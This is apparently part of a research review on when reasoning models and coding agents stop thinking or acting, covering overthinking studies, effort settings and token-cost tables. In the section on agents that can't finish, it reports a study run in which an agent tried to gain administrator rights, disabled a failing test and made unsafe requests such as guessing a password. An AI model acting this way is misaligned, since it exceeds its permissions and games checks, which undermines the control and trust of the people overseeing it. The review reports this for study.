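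Less thinking helps on some tasks outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they thought for longer, and capping their thinking tokens improved results. They also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification, and they did better when made to reason before matching their conclusion to an option. This extends the finding that extra thinking can be wasteful or harmful, but it doesn't show that the models could have chosen the right moment to stop, because the cap was imposed from outside.

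### Software agents that finish and carry on

An agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, and when to stop acting. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the first decision on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment. It took three forms: endless planning, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, and giving up based on a predicted outcome. A language model rated nearly 4,000 runs from 0 to 10 for overthinking.

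Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, a ratio of 1.6, although the paper's text gives it as nearly three. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.8 with low reasoning effort and 2.4 with high effort. So o1 overthought slightly less, in this sense, when it thought more, and shortening the chain of thought won't necessarily fix an agent that plans without testing anything. These models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

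Evidence on the second decision comes from late 2026. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version to find the step that first fixed the fault. This applies RFCS to agents. The table gives medians for SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent's model | Step of first correct fix | Steps after it | Share of the run after it |
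|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The last two are current commercial models, so late stopping isn't confined to the small models of early 2025. In the settings where Cim and colleagues categorized the later steps, 48–63% were verification, such as running tests, and much of the rest was reading the code. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, a later edit broke it and the agent submitted a faulty version.

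Like RFCS, the measure relies on an answer key that the agent doesn't have. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of all the tasks, and its first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct fix. If it had always stopped after its first edit, it would have solved about 36% of the tasks. Laguna-XS.2, on a set covering nine programming languages, would have solved about 25% instead of 48%. Some first edits were surely only the first part of a planned change, so these estimates are harsh on early stopping. Still, in runs where the first edit was wrong, much of the later work was necessary.

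An agent's check can also bring in new information. A model that repeats a sum is working from the same text, but running a test can reveal a fault that more thinking would not have found. But Cim and colleagues cite research showing that agents' own tests often accept wrong fixes, so a passed test isn't a reliable signal to stop either.

### Agents that can't finish

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added obstacles to otherwise solvable repairs, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. For each obstacle, they wrote down in advance what evidence would be enough to show that only outside help could remove it. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had encountered that evidence by step 5: a refused edit, the folder's ownership and a refused attempt to change its permissions. It then tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and stopped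 only when it reached its 80-step limit.

Across eight models, agents facing such permanent obstacles collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% used up the whole budget. Every request that the researchers classed as unsafe, such as guessing a password, came after the agent had enough evidence. The models differed greatly, and the two versions of GPT-5.6 never ran out of steps, though they still made 10 or 11 more calls after that point.

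"Sufficient evidence" here means that the facts were in the agent's record, not that the model had drawn the conclusion from them. In the second half of the experiment, which gives better evidence on that point, Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%, and 99.7% of the requests for help fully described the obstacle. So most models could identify the problem once they had an accepted way to pass it to a human. Part of what looks like not knowing when to stop may be a lack of permission to stop, although the original set-up did let agents end a run and report the work as unverified.

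The tool also caused some agents to stop too early. In ten runs, an agent asked for help with a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared, and submitted no repair. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which Alibaba's qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research task from start to finish. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds to await further instructions, having written a hypothesis but run no experiments.

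The finding that models stop late therefore carries over well to agents, but the explanation doesn't yet, because no one has shown that an agent's stop token or path confidence marks when the work is done. SAGE would also be awkward to apply, since each branch of the search would need its own copy of the files, and the output of a test isn't text that the model rated as likely.

### Confident errors

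A stopping rule based on confidence fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer. For example, the problem about James's sprints can't be answered if the number of sessions is missing. A rule that ends the thinking when confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95, a figure invented for this example, would still stop the model if it guessed an answer with that much confidence.

| Latest sentence in the chain | Trial answer | Confidence |
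|---|---|---|
| "3 × 60 = 180 metres." | 180 | 0.97 |
| "How many times a week does he run?" | 180 | 0.70 |
| "The problem doesn't give the number of sessions." | Not enough information | 0.96 |

The rule stops at the first row and reports 180. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would avoid this mistake but would also rule out the correct stop in the third row. The prompt adds to the difficulty because asking for the final answer encourages the model to give a number, and 180 is the obvious one. The model's confidence is then about which number to write, and is little evidence that any number would be justified.

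Gu and colleagues found a related pattern in real responses to incomplete questions. They measured the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is sure of each word. The original model usually gave an unsupported answer, with an average entropy of 0.36. After training with Judge-Then-Solve, the model usually abstained, and its average entropy rose to 0.63. The extra uncertainty was concentrated around the missing facts.

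This matters for path confidence because the expected log-probability of the next token is minus the entropy when a model samples from its own probabilities. Text with an average entropy of 0.36 will therefore have a Φ of around −0.36, and text with 0.63 will have around −0.63. If a single model produced both kinds of response, a search by Φ would tend to keep the unsupported answer and drop the abstention. The comparison is only suggestive because the figures come from two differently trained models whose responses also differ in length and format. Low average entropy can also come from repetitive text as well as from high confidence in a wrong answer.

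Settling the matter would require counting, for each kind of task, how many answers above a given confidence are wrong. None of these studies provides that count. The best search by Φ got eight mathematics problems in 100 wrong, and the error rate could be much higher on incomplete questions, where every definite answer is unsupported.

Tools can expose a confident error, but only if the model uses them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which thinking made an agent worse. In one, the agent did a computation in its chain of thought, reached a confident wrong answer and never ran the code. Without thinking, the same agent used the code correctly. In another, the agent concluded that it could not access an online document and gave up without searching for it. Ending the chain sooner would have helped only if the agent had then used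 the tool.

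## How models in use decide how long to think

Users of current reasoning models can usually choose how hard the model thinks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026). Two later models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, each have five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). If the user doesn't choose a level, the model uses the developer's default, which is medium for GPT-6 Astra and high for Fable 5.2.

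If a model thinks less because a user asked it to, that alone doesn't show that it knows when it has finished. How much evidence a setting provides about this depends on how the setting works.

### Limits, effort levels and adaptive thinking

The simplest control is a limit on output tokens. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers using GPT-5.5, explains that the limit covers both the thinking and the answer. A response that reaches the limit ends, sometimes before the user sees any text, and OpenAI still charges for the thinking. The company advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Early-exit methods also cut the thinking short, but they still let the model answer.

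Gemini models before version 3 have a separate token budget for thinking. According to Google Cloud, if the user doesn't set one, the model decides how much to think, up to 8,192 tokens. Gemini 3 introduced thinking levels in place of these budgets, and Anthropic now describes its own manual token budgets as a legacy setting.

Effort levels influence how much a model thinks without setting a hard limit. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". *Steering thinking*, an Anthropic guide from July 2026, says the effort value becomes part of the prompt. The model therefore processes the level along with the question, and the level can affect the probability of every token it writes, including the stop token. In the invented example of the ties, a low setting might raise the stop token's probability after the first "$800" from 10% to 60%. The user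 chooses roughly how much the model thinks, but the exact stopping point still depends on the model's probabilities.

The length of thinking also varies with the problem when the setting stays the same. OpenAI reports that at every effort level its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though its guide gives no figures. With Anthropic's version, called adaptive thinking, Claude almost always thinks at high effort but may answer a simple question without thinking at low or medium effort. Adaptive thinking is always on in Fable 5.2, and Anthropic lets the model determine "when and how much to think". Google Cloud says Gemini 3 also adjusts its thinking to the request by default.

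### How a model can learn an effort setting

Raschka explains that the basic recipe for training a reasoning model doesn't include effort levels, because it rewards only a correct answer and, in DeepSeek-R1's case, the right format. Microsoft AI writes in *MAI-Thinking-1*, its report on the reasoning model of that name, that the training stages before reinforcement learning gave the model broad knowledge but did not specify how it should allocate computation when answering. Microsoft AI then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, starting without any examples of reasoning. A model trained this way must have picked up its stopping habits mostly during reinforcement learning.

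To add effort levels, a developer has to connect the level in the prompt to the length of the response. There are several ways to do it:

- **Length targets.** Each practice prompt comes with a level or a number of tokens, and the reward falls as the response departs from the target.
- **Length penalties.** The reward subtracts a small amount for every token, and subtracts more at low effort than at high effort.
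- **Examples of different lengths.** The developer collects short and long correct responses, labels the short ones "low" and the long ones "high", and trains the model to imitate them.

OpenAI's guides explain how to use the settings but not which of these methods, if any, the company used to train them.

The choice matters for the question of knowledge. A model can learn to hit a target of 1,000 tokens without any sense of whether its answer is right. It only needs to keep track of length, and it may pad an easy problem to reach the target. With a penalty, the best length depends on the problem. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, each token costs λ, and a check takes *t* tokens. As before, *q* is the chance that the current answer is right, and *r* and *s* are the chances that a check repairs a wrong answer or spoils a right one. The check is worth making only if

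(1 − *q*)*r* − *qs* > λ*t*.

At the rates in *REIN*, the threshold was a *q* of about 92% for a check with no token penalty. For a 500-token check, it falls to 88% if the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens (high effort) and to 50% if the penalty is 0.1 (low effort).

In this scheme the user's setting determines the threshold for accepting an answer, and the model has to estimate *q*. When the threshold is lowered, a model that estimates *q* well would first drop the checks on its safest answers, while one that estimates it poorly would drop useful and useless checks alike. Anthropic warns that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, in long agent tasks at low effort. This suggests a poor estimate but doesn't prove it, since even a model with a perfect estimate would accept many doubtful answers if the threshold were 50%.

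### The price of the last points

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has run GPT-6 Astra at all five levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of professional work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores and token counts in the table come from the firm's *GPT-6 Astra* page. The fourth column shows the extra tokens used for each point gained over the level below.

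| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Extra tokens per extra point | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | – | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 0.9 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 2.5 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | no gain | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 11.0 million | 19.2 |

Output tokens for this model cost $50 per million. Going from low to medium effort uses 7.9 million more tokens, which cost $395, and raises the score by 9 points, or about $44 per point. Going from high to max uses 28.7 million more, which cost $1,435, and raises the score by 2 points, or about $720 per point. Each point gained from high to max therefore costs about sixteen times as much as one gained from low to medium. Because the scores are rounded, the true gain from high to max could be anywhere from one to three points.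 Even if it is three, each point would cost about ten times as much as one gained from low to medium.

Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern on an earlier version of the index, whose scores aren't comparable with these. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model's output grew elevenfold from low to max effort, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The final step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. Anthropic likewise advises that the newer Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain by high effort and that max often adds only a little.

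### Do current models still overthink?

GPT-6 Astra wrote 26% more at xhigh than at high and got the same rounded score, so the additional text did little for the results on average. More thinking may have helped on some hard tasks and hurt on others, or it may have gone mostly to tasks that the model failed at both levels. A user who selects xhigh has also asked for thoroughness, so a long response may show only that the model follows the setting.

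The token counts also cover more than thinking. Anthropic explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the effort level in its programming tool also controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before consulting the user. Some of the extra tokens in an agent's run therefore go toward gathering new information.

The delay before an answer begins is a more direct sign of how much a model thinks first. Artificial Analysis measured a delay of 5.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 200 seconds at max. The model writes about 45 tokens a second, so if it thinks at the same speed, it produces at most about 270 tokens before answering at medium effort and around 9,000 at max. If both settings were tested on the same requests, the change in setting alone increased the thinking more than thirtyfold.

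OpenAI notes in *Using GPT-6* that Astra tends to test its code thoroughly before treating a task as complete, and that it may run broader tests than necessary on small tasks. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to repeat or broaden tests only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. To follow that instruction well, the model would need some way to tell when another test is justified. OpenAI doesn't report how well the instruction works.

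Developers are clearly trying to get more from fewer tokens, and OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* to have done so on demanding tasks. Cost comparisons can exaggerate this progress, though. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Sol's prices for input and output tokens are a fifth of Astra's, so it would cost about 20% as much even if it used the same number of tokens. The remaining saving is roughly a quarter, and some of that could come from discounts for stored input rather than lower token use. Newer models don't always use fewer tokens, either. At max effort, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and scored 4 points higher.

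Comparisons between developers need particular care. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable scores 49.1% on a coding test at xhigh effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 41.1% at medium, so some of the gap may come from the different effort settings.

### Hidden chains and the action sense

RFCS would show how much of the thinking comes after the right answer, but outsiders can't compute it for most of these models. OpenAI gives users the number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary, but it withholds the reasoning itself. In one example in its guide, a response has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The user can't tell whether the answer first appeared after 100 of those tokens or after 1,000. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of Gemini's reasoning with an optional summary. A summary is a poor substitute for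 the full reasoning because it needn't keep the number of steps or show when an answer first appeared.

OpenAI also withholds what an outsider would need to test Huang and colleagues' claim about sampling. Developers using GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on can't change the random sampling settings or request the log-probabilities of tokens. So nobody outside the company can calculate path confidence for GPT-6 Astra, run TSearch on it or see whether a different sampler would shorten its chains. OpenAI's guides don't mention SAGE or a similar search, but this is weak evidence that the company doesn't use one, because SAGE is mainly used in training, which the guides don't cover.

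Adaptive thinking is the part of current practice that bears on the action sense of "know". If the length of thinking varies sensibly with the problem while the setting stays fixed, the model must be acting on some information about the problem. That information could be an estimate of difficulty made at the start. Anthropic says that Claude weighs the complexity of the request and thinks if deeper reasoning would improve the answer. The probe experiments found that a model's chance of success can be predicted from its hidden states before it writes anything, so the model could use such an early estimate to set how long it thinks, without ever checking whether it has thought enough.

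To show that a model knows when to stop in the action sense, we would need to compare its attempts at the same problem and find that it stops sooner when it reaches the right answer sooner. Token counts can't establish this, since wrong attempts may be longer only because they began with a bad approach. More of the work is visible when models act as agents, and in that setting current commercial models continued long after their first correct fix.

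The developers can read their own models' chains, so they could measure RFCS at each effort level, and anyone could do the same with an open-weight model that has such levels. Comparing low and high effort on the same problems would be especially useful. If the first right answer came after about the same number of tokens at both levels, and only the text after it shrank at low effort, the setting would mainly control when the model stops. If the working before the answer shrank just as much as the text after it, the setting would mainly control how tersely the model reasons.
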